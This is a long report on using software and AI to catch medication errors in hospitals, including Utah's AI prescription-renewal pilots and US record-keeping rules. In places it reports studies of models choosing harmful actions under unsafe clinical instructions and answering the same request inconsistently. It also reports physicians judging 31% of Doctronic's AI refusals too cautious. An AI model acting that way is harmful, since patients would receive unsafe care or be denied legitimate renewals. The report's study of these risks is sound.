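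Lester and colleagues also conclude that showing the software's confidence protected pharmacists when it approved a wrong bottle. They base this on pharmacists rejecting 83.3% of these bottles when confidence was shown and 76.7% when it wasn't. But each pharmacist saw only two such bottles, so the rates come from 25 and 23 rejections out of 30 decisions, and a difference of two could easily be chance.

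The trial used a session of about an hour, with errors in 24% of bottles, whereas Lester and colleagues put the dispensing error rate in practice at 1.5%. The trial is good evidence that the software can help an attentive pharmacist, but not of how many errors the software would catch on a busy afternoon.

Injections are harder to recognise because many are clear liquids, so a camera has to rely on labels. A head-mounted camera can compare the label on the vial with the label on the syringe while someone draws up the drug. It could catch a nurse drawing morphine into a syringe labelled hydromorphone. If the syringe arrives from the pharmacy mislabelled, a bedside camera has nothing to compare the label with.

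*Low-cost head-mounted camera system for medication-error detection* (Nsumba, Kaitesi and colleagues, 2026) describes a device built in Uganda from about $100 of parts. It beeps when it detects a mismatch and needs no network or mains power. By the paper's estimate, barcode systems cost a facility $20,000 to more than $200,000, so a cheap camera could matter most in hospitals that can't afford scanners. Staff wore the device in eight surgical sessions and recorded more than 20 hours of video. The pilot tested comfort and reliability but did not measure how many errors the device caught.

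The accuracy figures for wearable cameras come from earlier work with a different system, which detected swapped vials with 99.6% sensitivity and 98.8% specificity. Swaps occurred in 165 of the 418 draw-ups in that work, a far higher share than in ordinary care.

### Language models that review orders

Like a pharmacist and unlike a scanner, a language model can compare an order with the whole chart. Ong and colleagues planted 91 prescribing errors in 40 written cases and had six pharmacists in Singapore review them with and without a model. The pharmacists found 46% of the errors alone and 61% with the model, but with so few participants the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.38). Of the errors that could cause serious harm, the pharmacists found 66% with the model, about one and a half times as many as they found alone. The model by itself found 52% of these.

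Pharmacists found fewer dosing errors with the model, however: 43%, compared with 52% alone. Ong and colleagues suggest that the model had not learned from carefully selected, current dosing guidance, and they compare the result with research in which wrong AI predictions made radiologists less accurate. The drop may also be due to chance. The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is far behind current models, so the detection rates are a poor guide to what a model would find today, but the risk that a pharmacist checks a dose less carefully once the model has passed it doesn't depend on the model's age.

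There is some evidence from live care for a narrower task, which is checking medication directions. Pais, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*, trained a language model on 1,000 expert-annotated directions from Amazon Pharmacy. It picks out items such as the dose and frequency and assembles them into instructions for the patient. When the pharmacy used it in live operation, near misses, which are errors that staff correct before they reach a patient, fell by 33%. However, the system checks only whether the directions say what the prescriber meant, so it would pass on a clear instruction to take the wrong dose.

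Doximity's October 2026 results directly concern dosing, but they come from the vendor's comparison of its own product with other models. Hughes describes the new dose-checking tool as the company's latest attempt to stand out while large AI companies move into healthcare. Outperforming general-purpose models that make many errors is a weak standard for a safety check. Before buying the tool, a hospital would want to know who chose the test doses and how many correct doses the tool flagged as wrong.

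### Eleven alarms for one error

The number of correct doses flagged matters because almost all doses are correct. Suppose 1 dose in 1,000 is wrong and the checker has 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity. It will almost certainly flag the wrong dose, but it will also flag 1% of the 999 correct ones, or about 10. Staff therefore get about 11 alarms per 1,000 doses, of which about 1 is real.

With sensitivity *s*, specificity *c* and error rate *p*:

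share of alarms that are real = (*s* × *p*) ÷ (*s* × *p* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *p*))

| Error rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alarms per 1,000 doses | Share that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 99% | 11 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.6% | 98.8% | 13 | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 99.9% | 2 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 99% | 20 | 50% |

The second row uses the accuracy of the earlier wearable camera. Even that system would give about 12 false alarms for each real one if swaps were this rare.

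A nurse who has investigated ten false alarms will probably check the eleventh alarm less carefully. If staff start to dismiss half of the real alarms, the checker's practical sensitivity falls from 99% to about 50%. False alarms can also cause errors. In the bottle-checking trial, pharmacists rejected many more correct bottles when the software wrongly recommended rejecting them. On a ward, the equivalent error could leave a patient in pain waiting for a correct dose.

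Even careful staff can have a high override rate. In the first row, a perfectly careful team would override 91% of alarms, close to the 95% that Ong and colleagues mention. The hospital needs to know how many of the *real* alarms staff dismiss.

If each alarm takes five minutes to resolve, 11 alarms take 55 minutes, whereas a second nurse checking all 1,000 doses at 6.4 minutes each would need about 107 hours. Software can therefore be worth using even if most of its alarms are false, provided that staff still read them.

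Raising specificity helps more than catching the last few missed errors. Going from 99% to 99.9% specificity removes nine of every ten false alarms, while the same improvement in sensitivity catches one more error in roughly every 110,000 doses. The alarm's wording also matters, because a nurse can resolve "vial says morphine, order says hydromorphone" in seconds, but "possible medication error" doesn't identify the problem.

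### Replacing the second person

Software is quick and can check every dose equally well at any hour. Some nurses in the simulation by Douglass and colleagues accepted a senior colleague's reassurance, which would not change a scanner's result. These are good reasons to replace the second person with software for matching a product to an order.

Language models are less consistent, and pressure can change their answers. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a study led by Mount Sinai in New York that tested 20 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models received unsafe clinical instructions and had to choose between harmful and safe actions in 601 prepared cases. They chose a harmful action 16.6% of the time. A brief reminder to verify or escalate unsafe requests cut this to 10.1%, and 19 of the 20 models improved.

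The researchers also repeated identical requests ten times. In 80.4% of these groups, all ten answers fell into the same category, but in some of the others the answers switched between safe and harmful. The cases were multiple-choice, and the study doesn't estimate how often models would harm patients in a hospital. Its results are still a reason for a hospital to test a model repeatedly on the same order, and to withhold the prescriber's argument for the dose until the model has given its answer. Nurses and pharmacists also need to reach their own answer before they see that argument.

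Software can also use only the information that someone enters or a device measures. A nurse at the bedside may notice that the patient is already hard to wake, or that the line runs to the wrong pump.

Software has no legal standing as a witness, so if it replaces the second nurse for a 0.2 mg dose of hydromorphone, the first nurse may still have to find a colleague to witness the disposal of the rest of the vial. The hospital would then save less time than it expected. For that drug, it may be better to keep the colleague and have them read the syringe before the dose, while the scanner checks the product.

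### When one model checks another

A hospital might use one language model to check another's recommendations. If both come from the same supplier, they may have been trained on the same texts, including the old hydromorphone label with its higher starting dose. They may also be given the same faulty medication list, or instructions from the same engineers. The checker would then tend to miss the first model's errors.

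Suppose the checker finds 90% of wrong doses in a general test. It then reviews 100 wrong doses, 50 of which come from a cause that both models share. If it misses all 50 of these and finds 90% of the rest, 55 wrong doses get through, compared with the 10 expected from the general test.

Running the same model twice can expose random slips if the two answers differ, but it won't catch a mistake the model makes both times. A model from another supplier is probably better, though it may have been trained on many of the same documents. A fixed rule that calculates the dose limit from the kidney test result is likely to fail for different reasons than a language model, so it may be a better second checker than another language model, even though it is much less capable.

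### Automatic approval and the Utah trials

With automatic approval, software clears orders it classes as low-risk and sends the rest to a pharmacist. *No longer a distant concept, AI is in health-system pharmacy* (Collins, May 2025) described AI-assisted approval of hospital orders as still in the pilot stages.

The software's value depends on what pharmacists do with the time it saves. Suppose 10 of 1,000 orders are dangerous, and a pharmacist who reviews them all catches 7, so 3 go ahead. The software then approves 800 orders automatically, including 1 of the dangerous ones. If the pharmacist still catches 70% of the other 9, an average of 3.7 dangerous orders go ahead, which is worse than before. If the lighter workload raises the pharmacist's catch rate to 80%, the average is 2.8, which is slightly better than before. A hospital can reduce this risk by never classing an intravenous opioid,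 insulin or heparin as low-risk.

Utah is testing automatic approval outside hospitals. The state waived its own requirements for these pilots, and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

| Company | What the AI may issue | Physician review | Controlled drugs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctronic | Renewals from a list of 192 drugs | Before issue for 250 patients, afterwards for the next 1,000, then 5–10% each month | Excluded |
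| Legion Health | Renewals of psychiatric maintenance drugs | Before issue for 250 requests, afterwards for the next 1,000, then monthly samples | Excluded, as are all benzodiazepines and antipsychotics |
| Nolla Health | First prescriptions and refills for acne | Before issue for 100 patients, daily afterwards for 500, then weekly samples | Not offered, because it covers only acne treatments for the skin |

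Nolla launched in September 2026, and its pilot runs until 5 October 2027, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). A fourth company, August AI, also has permission to renew routine prescriptions but had not begun by 8 October.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes Doctronic's process for renewing prescriptions with AI. The patient photographs the bottle or label, and the software looks for a newer prescription in Surescripts, a US prescription network. If the dose or schedule has changed, the request goes to a physician. This check could catch an out-of-date entry like the one in the hydromorphone case. The software then asks about side effects, other drugs and recent tests. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came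 from an AI. A language model also reviews every patient interaction, but it is part of Doctronic's own monitoring system, so it could make the same errors as the first model.

Doctronic's list excludes controlled drugs but still includes dangerous ones, such as the anticoagulants apixaban and rivaroxaban, and glipizide, which can lower blood sugar too far. It also excludes all injectable drugs, including insulin and heparin.

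In August 2026, seven months after the launch, physicians were still reviewing every Doctronic renewal before it was issued. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they asked for more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. Doctronic also gives a figure of 97%, which counts a renewal as appropriate if either physician approved it. Because a second review can only raise the figure, 91% is the better estimate of how often one careful reviewer would approve a renewal the AI recommended.

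For comparison, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires Legion to reach more than 98% agreement in its first stage and more than 99% in its second. The 91% figure is well short of both thresholds, though a request for more information isn't necessarily a finding that the AI was wrong. The physicians worked for Doctronic, and the state has since begun an independent review.

Physicians judged 31% of the AI's refusals too cautious, and Doctronic says it can tune the system to approve more. That would reduce false alarms, but it could also let through some renewals the current system would stop.

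About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to its page on the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic itself rated the disagreements between its AI and the supervising clinicians as minor-to-moderate risk at most. Outside testers found weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit, but hard stops guard against renewals of controlled drugs.

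In April 2026 the state's medical licensing board called for the pilot's immediate suspension, arguing that each refill needs a clinical reassessment and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years (Utah Medical Board, 2026). The early results don't settle this objection, because the harm would take longer than five months to appear. Even if physicians found no dangerous renewals among the first 250 patients, the true rate could be as high as 1.2%.

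The later stages give weaker protection because a review after the renewal is issued isn't a second check. Fierce Healthcare also reports that Doctronic will sample 10% of cases in its second stage, whereas the agreement calls for a review of every decision for 1,000 patients. If the AI issues 1,000 renewals a month and 5 are dangerous, a 5% sample has about a 23% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample has about a 41% chance. The next month's sample may be soon enough for an acne cream, but a patient who should have stopped apixaban could bleed before anyone reviews the case.

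## Recording why a recommendation was followed, changed or rejected

A reviewer who samples AI decisions weeks later depends on what the hospital recorded at the time. An ordinary order for hydromorphone 0.2 mg lists the drug, the dose and the prescriber. It doesn't show that software proposed 2 mg, that the prescriber first accepted this dose, or that a pharmacist stopped it.

### Which fields to record

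| Field | Question it answers later | Who or what fills it in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendation as shown | What did the clinician see? | Software |
| Software version | Which other patients got advice from this version? | Software |
| Inputs | Was the mistake in the chart or in the software? | Software |
| Response | Did the clinician follow, change or reject the recommendation? | Software, from the order |
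| Action taken instead | What did the clinician order? | Software, from the order |
| Reason | Which fact about the patient settled the matter? | Prescriber |
| Who decided | Whom can a reviewer ask? | Software, from the login |
| Who checked | Did someone estimate the dose before seeing the recommendation? | Pharmacist |
| Times | Did the check come before the dose? | Software |
| Outcome | What happened to the patient? | Software, by a link to the chart |

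Staff need to type only the reason and the pharmacist's estimate. The software can fill in the rest if the vendor stores that data and lets the hospital export it.

The record should keep the exact wording shown on the screen, including any explanation. Asking the software again later may not reproduce it, because language models can give different answers to the same request, as the Mount Sinai researchers found. The recorded version number has to identify the model, its instructions and the reference texts behind it, because a vendor can change any of these without renaming the product.

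The record should hold a copy of each chart entry as the software received it, with its date and route, because staff may correct the chart afterwards. The software's own explanation of what it relied on is weaker evidence, since it can be fluent and still be wrong.

The system should add each new response to the record and keep the earlier ones. Suppose the prescriber accepts a recommended dose of 2 mg, then changes it to 0.2 mg after the pharmacist calls. If the second response overwrites the first, the prescriber appears to have spotted the error alone. The hospital would then overestimate how well its prescribers notice wrong doses.

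Medicare's WISeR pilot, in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance, shows why it is useful to record both the software's answer and the final decision. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. If the reviewers overturned none of the AI's approvals, they approved about 58% of the requests it had not, a figure that can't be calculated from the final decisions alone.

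### A useful record and a useless one

Both of these invented records describe the 78-year-old's hydromorphone order.

| Field | Useful record | Useless record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendation as shown | Hydromorphone 2 mg by vein. "Patient has previously received hydromorphone 2 mg." | Blank |
| Software version | 4.2, with drug reference of 1 March | Blank |
| Inputs | Old medication list: hydromorphone 2 mg tablet, by mouth, stopped 14 months ago. No kidney result received | Blank |
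| Response | Accepted 14:03, changed 14:14 | Overridden |
| Action taken instead | Hydromorphone 0.2 mg by vein over 3 minutes | Hydromorphone 0.2 mg |
| Reason | "2 mg was an old oral dose. Poor kidney function, takes no opioids now." | "Clinically appropriate" |
| Who decided | Dr A | Dr A |
| Who checked | Pharmacist B, who first wrote "0.2 mg, no more than 0.5 mg" | Blank |
| Times | Shown 14:02, pharmacist's estimate 14:09, dose given 14:25 | 14:14 |
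| Outcome | Links to pain, sleepiness and breathing at 14:45. No naloxone | Blank |

"Clinically appropriate" would fit either the 2 mg or the 0.2 mg dose. The useful reason is 14 words long. Its first sentence shows the software team that the route was missing. The second gives the next nurse or doctor grounds for caution if the patient is still in pain and someone suggests 2 mg again.

A good outcome doesn't prove that the decision was right, because some patients would survive a 2 mg dose. Linking the decision record to the outcome is still useful, since a reviewer who finds naloxone in the chart will want to look at that record first.

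### What a recorded reason can do

Writing a reason can make the prescriber stop and look at the chart. The written reason can also inform colleagues, help the hospital fix the software, and serve as evidence if an investigator or court later examines the decision.

These purposes require different designs. Asking for a reason can change the prescriber's mind only if the prompt appears before they sign. To inform the pharmacist and the nurse, the reason must appear on the screens they use. A team repairing the software needs detailed reasons that it can also sort and count. A prescriber thinking about a possible lawsuit may choose a safe phrase such as "benefits outweigh risks", which gives that team almost no useful information.

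### Lists and free text

The most detailed figures on override reasons come from alerts about drug interactions. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) covers 10 US sites, which together offered their clinicians 177 different reasons. One site offered 3 and another 100. The researchers sorted the reasons into 12 categories, and three categories accounted for 78% of all overrides: "will monitor or take precautions", "not clinically significant" and "benefit outweighs risk".

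With a list of 3 reasons, prescribers have to record different kinds of cases under the same reason. A busy prescriber given 100 will probably pick the first one that fits. Some sites also offered reasons unrelated to drug interactions.

The popular reason "will monitor" is also only a promise, so it doesn't show whether anyone did the monitoring. Wright and colleagues recommend alerts that let the clinician act immediately. For hydromorphone, choosing "will monitor" could open an order for sleepiness and breathing checks at set times. Other reasons deferred to a colleague, although colleagues often couldn't see those reasons.

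The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) has sponsored an attempt at a common scheme for classifying override reasons. In *An Initial Taxonomy of Override Reasons for PC CDS Recommendations*, Boxwala, Correa and colleagues (2024) drew on 30 articles and on 150 reasons supplied by six organisations, including three health systems. ("PC CDS" is patient-centred clinical decision support, which takes account of factors such as the patient's preferences.) The researchers sorted the reasons into six domains and refined them through interviews. The examples below are invented to show how the domains could apply to an opioid.

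| Domain | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Does not apply to the patient | The patient stopped taking opioids last year |
| Arrives in the wrong context | The prompt appeared after the nurse gave the dose |
| Rests on doubtful evidence | The starting dose comes from an old label |
| Raises concerns about health outcomes | The dose could stop the patient's breathing |
| Conflicts with the patient's preferences | The patient would accept more pain to stay alert |
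| Is inconvenient or not feasible | The ward can't monitor the patient closely tonight |

More than one domain can fit the same decision. A prescriber who rejects the 2 mg dose could reasonably choose the first domain, because the patient no longer takes opioids, or the fourth, because 2 mg is dangerous. The totals will partly depend on which one the prescriber thinks of. The software team would not learn from either choice that the program ignored the word "oral".

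Boxwala and colleagues designed the taxonomy for analysts, who would match a hospital's own reasons to it afterwards. They consider its terms too general to show clinicians and describe their validation as limited and mostly qualitative. They also keep "patient refuses" without context separate from the main scheme, because they want tools to collect something more specific.

A second AHRQ report, *Approaches to Standardizing Override Reasons for Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support* (Boxwala, Correa and colleagues, 2025), gives example reasons that a clinician could use for each of the taxonomy's 28 subdomains. Some contain a blank, as in "Contraindication: ____". Four experts, only one of them a clinician, commented on the first version before a larger working group reviewed it. The report proposes pilot tests in several health systems as a next step.

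Shared wording would make reasons easier to count. The report cites two real phrases, "Inaccurate allergy" and "Allergy is erroneous", which mean the same thing but which a computer would treat as different reasons. CDS Hooks, a standard that lets outside programs send recommendations to a record system, already has a place for a list of override reasons. Boxwala and colleagues suggest registering codes for the taxonomy with HL7, the organisation behind that standard, and later proposing them for SNOMED CT, a large clinical vocabulary.

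In one of their examples, clinicians often choose "Benefits outweigh risks" when they prescribe high doses of opioids after surgery, so the hospital might adjust the alert's threshold for short-term surgical pain and give clinicians more guidance. That would make sense if the clinicians were right, but they may have just picked the handiest phrase on the list. In that case, a higher threshold would remove warnings that some patients needed. Someone should read a sample of the charts before the hospital changes the threshold.

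Free text can capture an error nobody expected. Before the hydromorphone case, a committee would hardly have thought to list "copied an oral dose into an intravenous order" as a reason. When staff don't have time to read hundreds of notes, a language model can now do a first sort while a person checks a sample. Ideally, the model should be unrelated to the software that made the recommendations.

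A short list of reasons with one line of text is probably best for high-risk drugs. For an opioid dose, the list could be "kidney function", "opioid use", "age", "other sedating drugs", "wrong source entry" and "other". The prescriber ticks every reason that applies, so that the reasons can be counted, and writes the deciding fact to explain what happened.

### Reasons that colleagues can see

Accountable justification is a way to change clinicians' behaviour by requiring them to explain questionable choices in the patient's record, where colleagues can read the explanations.

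The best-known trial concerned antibiotics for infections such as colds, which antibiotics don't help. Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, randomised 47 practices with 248 clinicians to receive none, one, two or all three interventions for 18 months. In one intervention, accountable justification, the record system asked for a reason whenever a clinician prescribed an antibiotic for one of these infections. If the clinician left it blank, the system entered "no justification given" in the record. A clinician who cancelled the antibiotic didn't have to write anything.

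| Intervention | Inappropriate antibiotic rate at start | Rate at 18 months | Extra change compared with control (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (control) | 24.1% | 13.1% | – |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | −7.0 points (−9.1 to −2.9) |
| Emails comparing clinicians with top performers | 19.9% | 3.7% | −5.2 points (−6.9 to −1.6) |
| Suggested alternatives to antibiotics | 22.1% | 6.1% | −5.0 points (−7.8 to 0.1) |

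The rate fell from 23.2% to 5.2% with the prompt, but practices without any intervention also improved by 11 points. The prompt accounts for about 7 points of the fall, which is still a large effect given that clinicians only had to type one line.

The effect faded after the prompt was removed. *Effects of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care 12 Months After Stopping Interventions* (Linder, Meeker and colleagues, 2017) reports that in the year after the trial, the rate of inappropriate antibiotic prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% in practices that had used accountable justification and fell from 14.2% to 11.8% in control practices. The gap shrank from about 8 points to less than 2. A hospital that wants the benefit will therefore probably have to keep the prompt, and the typing it requires, indefinitely.

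A later trial came closer to testing high-alert drugs. Persell, Petito and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability*, randomised 60 clinics. Half received education alone, and the other half also got alerts that stressed potential harms, social norms and accountability. Among patients aged 75 or over, the alerts reduced overtreatment of diabetes with drugs that lower blood sugar by 1.4 patients per 100 a year (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 2.9). They reduced unnecessary prostate cancer tests by 8.7 per 100. The trial can't separate the effect of accountability from that of the other features. The effect on diabetes treatment was small, perhaps because stopping a long-standing treatment is harder than not ordering a test, which suggests that the antibiotic result may not hold for every drug.

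These results are hard to apply to AI recommendations because a recommendation may be wrong, whereas the researchers in the antibiotic trial had good grounds for thinking that fewer prescriptions meant better care. If clinicians must write a public explanation whenever they reject a recommendation, they will probably reject fewer, including some they should reject. The same pressure that reduced needless antibiotic prescriptions could lead a hesitant junior doctor to accept a recommendation for 2 mg of hydromorphone.

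Tying the prompt to the dose would be safer. If an order exceeded the kidney-adjusted limit, the prescriber would have to write a reason that the pharmacist and nurse could see, whether the dose came from the software or the prescriber. A prescriber who rejected the software's 2 mg and ordered 0.2 mg would then not have to justify the change to them. The hospital would still want a brief reason for the rejection so that it could fix the software, but this could go to the software team without delaying the order.

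### Whether following a recommendation also needs a reason

Many systems require a reason only when the clinician overrides a recommendation, so they miss the most dangerous cases, in which the clinician accepts a wrong one. In the earlier example of 100 wrong doses, prescribers noticed 60 and accepted 40. A log of override reasons would include the reasons for rejecting the 60 but none for accepting the 40.

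Requiring reasons only for overrides also makes accepting a recommendation quicker than rejecting it. A busy prescriber can accept with one click but must stop and type to reject. The difference may be only half a minute, but it favours acceptance every time, so a hospital worried about automation bias should avoid it.

The obvious fix is to require clinicians to record a reason every time they follow, change or reject a high-risk recommendation. The added work depends mainly on how many recommendations the rule covers. Typing each reason might take 30 seconds, but this is a guess.

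| Which responses need a reason | Reasons a year | Typing time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overrides of 5,000 high-risk recommendations, if clinicians override 10% | 500 | 4 hours |
| All 5,000 high-risk recommendations | 5,000 | 42 hours |
| Overrides of 100,000 alerts of every kind, if clinicians override 90% | 90,000 | 750 hours |

The 90% override rate in the last row is the top of the range that Boxwala and colleagues report. They add that overrides are often justified, so clinicians would spend much of those 750 hours explaining why they had dismissed bad alerts. Explaining every high-risk decision would take far less time, about a sixth of the 250 hours that the pharmacists' separate estimates took in the earlier example.

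A bigger objection than time is that a prescriber who agrees with the software has little to say and will soon type "agree" or paste the same sentence every time. A minimum length wouldn't help much, since people can pad their answers. Such reasons are worse than blanks because they make it look as if somebody thought about the decision.

If the prescriber enters a dose before the recommendation appears, the record already contains evidence of independent thought, and typing a number takes only a few seconds. The prescriber then has to give a written reason only if the final dose differs substantially from that estimate. A prescriber who first entered 0.2 mg and then ordered the 2 mg the software recommended would have to name the fact that justified the increase. "Missed that the patient takes morphine daily" is a good answer. If the prescriber writes only "AI recommendation", which is not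 an adequate reason, the pharmacist knows to check the order more closely.

This design still misses the error if the prescriber makes the same mistake as the software and enters 2 mg at the start. The record would show that the two agreed, and the pharmacist's separate estimate would have to catch the mistake. The design also relies on the system hiding the recommendation, which many products may not do. A hospital that can't hide it could ask the prescriber to confirm the route and date of the source entry, which takes a few seconds and would have exposed the old tablet dose.

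In an emergency, the order should go ahead without any typing. The system can automatically record the recommendation, the response and the times, and the prescriber can add the reason when the patient is stable. The system should mark this reason as a later entry, because people remember their reasoning differently once they know the outcome.

### The US rule on feedback data

US rules already require some record software to collect part of this. The federal health department's Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies record systems. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to take part in Medicare's programmes for sharing health data. ONC's HTI-1 rule requires certified software to let users give feedback on decision support and let selected staff export that feedback in a computer-readable format. HIMSS's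 *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists six items: the intervention, the action taken, the user's feedback, the user, the date and the location.

The feedback duty covers "evidence-based" support, meaning rules that people wrote from published evidence, such as a dose limit for patients with poor kidney function. It doesn't cover software that learned from data, which ONC classes as "predictive" support, so it doesn't apply to the hydromorphone recommendation. A hospital can ask its vendor to apply the same export to AI recommendations, but the rule doesn't require the vendor to agree.

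The six items would also make an incomplete record, because they leave out the wording of the recommendation, the software version, the inputs, the second checker and the outcome. The export is separate from the patient's chart, and at least one vendor states in its guide that feedback doesn't go into the chart. A nurse who opens the chart may therefore never see why the prescriber rejected 2 mg.

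### What HTI-5 changes

On 28 October 2026 ONC published a deregulatory rule called HTI-5. It removes 14 of the 60 criteria in ONC's certification programme and revises seven more, including the one on decision support.

The feedback duty very probably remains in force. ONC's proposal (Federal Register, 2025) deleted the paragraph before it but kept the feedback paragraph under a new number. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reports that ONC then scaled the plan back significantly, and a narrower rule is unlikely to have dropped a duty that the broader proposal kept. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) lists what ONC removed for predictive tools, and feedback isn't on the list. A hospital that depends on the export should still check the amended text of 45 CFR 170.315(b)(11)(ii).

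The larger change is that HTI-5 ends two requirements covering predictive tools supplied with certified software. Since January 2025, the software has had to make 31 "source attributes" of each tool available to users, including the data it learned from, its intended patients, its known risks and its performance. Developers have also had to manage the tool's risks.

ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) makes the rule effective 60 days after publication, except for some amendments that take effect on 1 January 2027. The sixtieth day is a Sunday, and Nonalgorithmic gives Monday 28 December 2026 as the effective date for the changes to predictive tools.

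In its proposal, ONC argued that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the attributes. It knew of no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had looked at them. When ONC introduced the requirement, it expected better sepsis prediction alone to save up to $3 billion over ten years, but it later found no sign of the expected benefits.

That is a fair point about the bedside, where a nurse won't read how a developer validated a model. But a hospital committee that consults the attributes before buying a tool has no reason to publicize it, so the lack of public evidence is a poor measure of whether anyone used them. The requirement had also been in force for less than a year when ONC proposed removing it. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments opposed the removal, and that some identified the real readers as hospitals' governance,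 purchasing and safety teams.

The loss also affects override records. If a reviewer finds that version 4.2 gave a 78-year-old with poor kidneys ten times a suitable dose, the next step is to find out whether the developer tested that version on such patients. The attributes were meant to help answer that. From 28 December, a hospital can count on getting this information only if its contract requires it. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase agreements, updated for every new version of the model, and to keep their own records of overridden alerts, reversed outputs and how long each review took. The same contract could require the vendor to export the exact recommendation, the version and the inputs for every high-risk order, since the hospital can't reconstruct these later.

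## Who answers for following or overriding AI advice

If the 2 mg of hydromorphone reaches the patient and stops their breathing, lawyers and investigators will want the decision record. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) distinguishes legal liability, professional accountability, institutional governance and regulatory oversight. A court can order someone to pay the patient, a licensing board can stop someone from practising, a hospital can change how it works, and a product regulator can restrict the software. One dose could lead to all four. Agyei uses "accountability vacuum" for the common situation in which plenty of law applies but nobody has clearly assigned the work of validating, monitoring and correcting a clinical AI system.

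### What a patient has to prove

Most claims over a wrong dose are for negligence. The patient has to show that someone owed them a duty of care, breached it and so caused an injury. A court finds a breach if the person fell short of the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably careful practitioner would have done in the same circumstances, so a bad outcome alone isn't enough.

Countries differ in who judges whether a doctor's care met the legal standard. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) explains that US juries usually choose between experts hired by each side, whereas German courts rely heavily on a court-appointed independent expert. In England a judge decides, and a doctor usually has a defence if a responsible body of doctors would have done the same and their view stands up to logical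 analysis.

For the 78-year-old, an expert would start with the reduced doses on the product label. The prescriber couldn't answer that by saying "the software recommended it", because a careful prescriber would have looked at the kidney result. Rejecting a particular recommendation also isn't negligent just because the software is more accurate on average.

Causation can be harder to prove than breach. If the pharmacist should have questioned the dose and didn't, the patient still has to show that a question would probably have changed it. In one of the Pennsylvania cases, the prescriber insisted on a tenfold dose after a nurse objected. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* describes a further difficulty with AI, which is that the cause of an error is hard to establish if nobody can tell how the software reached its output. A saved copy of the inputs would remove much of that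 difficulty here, since it would show a tablet dose with its route.

### Who could be liable for the 2 mg dose

More than one party can be liable for the same injury. In this table the patient received the full 2 mg, and the entries are examples of what a record might contain.

| Party | Possible breach | Record that helps them | Record that hurts them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prescriber | Ordered the dose without considering age, kidneys or opioid use | The screen showed "2 mg" with no route, and the kidney result arrived later | The kidney result was on the screen, and the prescriber accepted the dose within seconds |
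| Pharmacist | Approved an unsafe order | A separate estimate of 0.2 mg and a call to the prescriber | The pharmacist opened only the software's rationale |
| Nurse | Gave a dose that a careful nurse would have questioned, or monitored poorly | A question to the prescriber, and breathing checks on time | No check for an hour after the injection |
| Second checker | Signed without checking | The policy asked only for a comparison with the order, and the checker made it | A signature three seconds after the first |
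| Hospital | Installed the software without testing it, or ignored earlier warnings | Test results for patients with kidney disease | Twelve earlier overrides for the same fault and no response |
| Software maker | Sold a product that dropped the route | A visible warning that the route was missing | The same fault at other hospitals in the same version |

A nurse can't rely on the order alone, because nurses have their own duty to question a dose that looks dangerous. If the hospital limited the second check to the syringe, the second checker has a better defence, and more of the fault lies with whoever designed the check.

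The hospital usually answers for its employees' negligence as well as its own. In England, patients normally claim against the NHS trust, so a nurse or doctor employed there rarely pays personally. US physicians often aren't hospital employees, and patients commonly sue them by name. US physicians therefore have more reason to care what the record shows, and their interests sometimes conflict with the hospital's. For instance, a physician may want to prove that the hospital knew about the software's fault.

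AI makers currently bear less of the risk than healthcare providers. In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026), Brian Anderson, who heads the industry group Coalition for Health AI, says that providers are the liable party in most US states when something goes wrong with an AI tool. He also describes a "standoff" between hospitals and leading AI developers over who will control AI agents and be responsible for them. Utah is considering shared liability, and Doctronic, which runs the prescription-renewal pilot there, has bought malpractice insurance.

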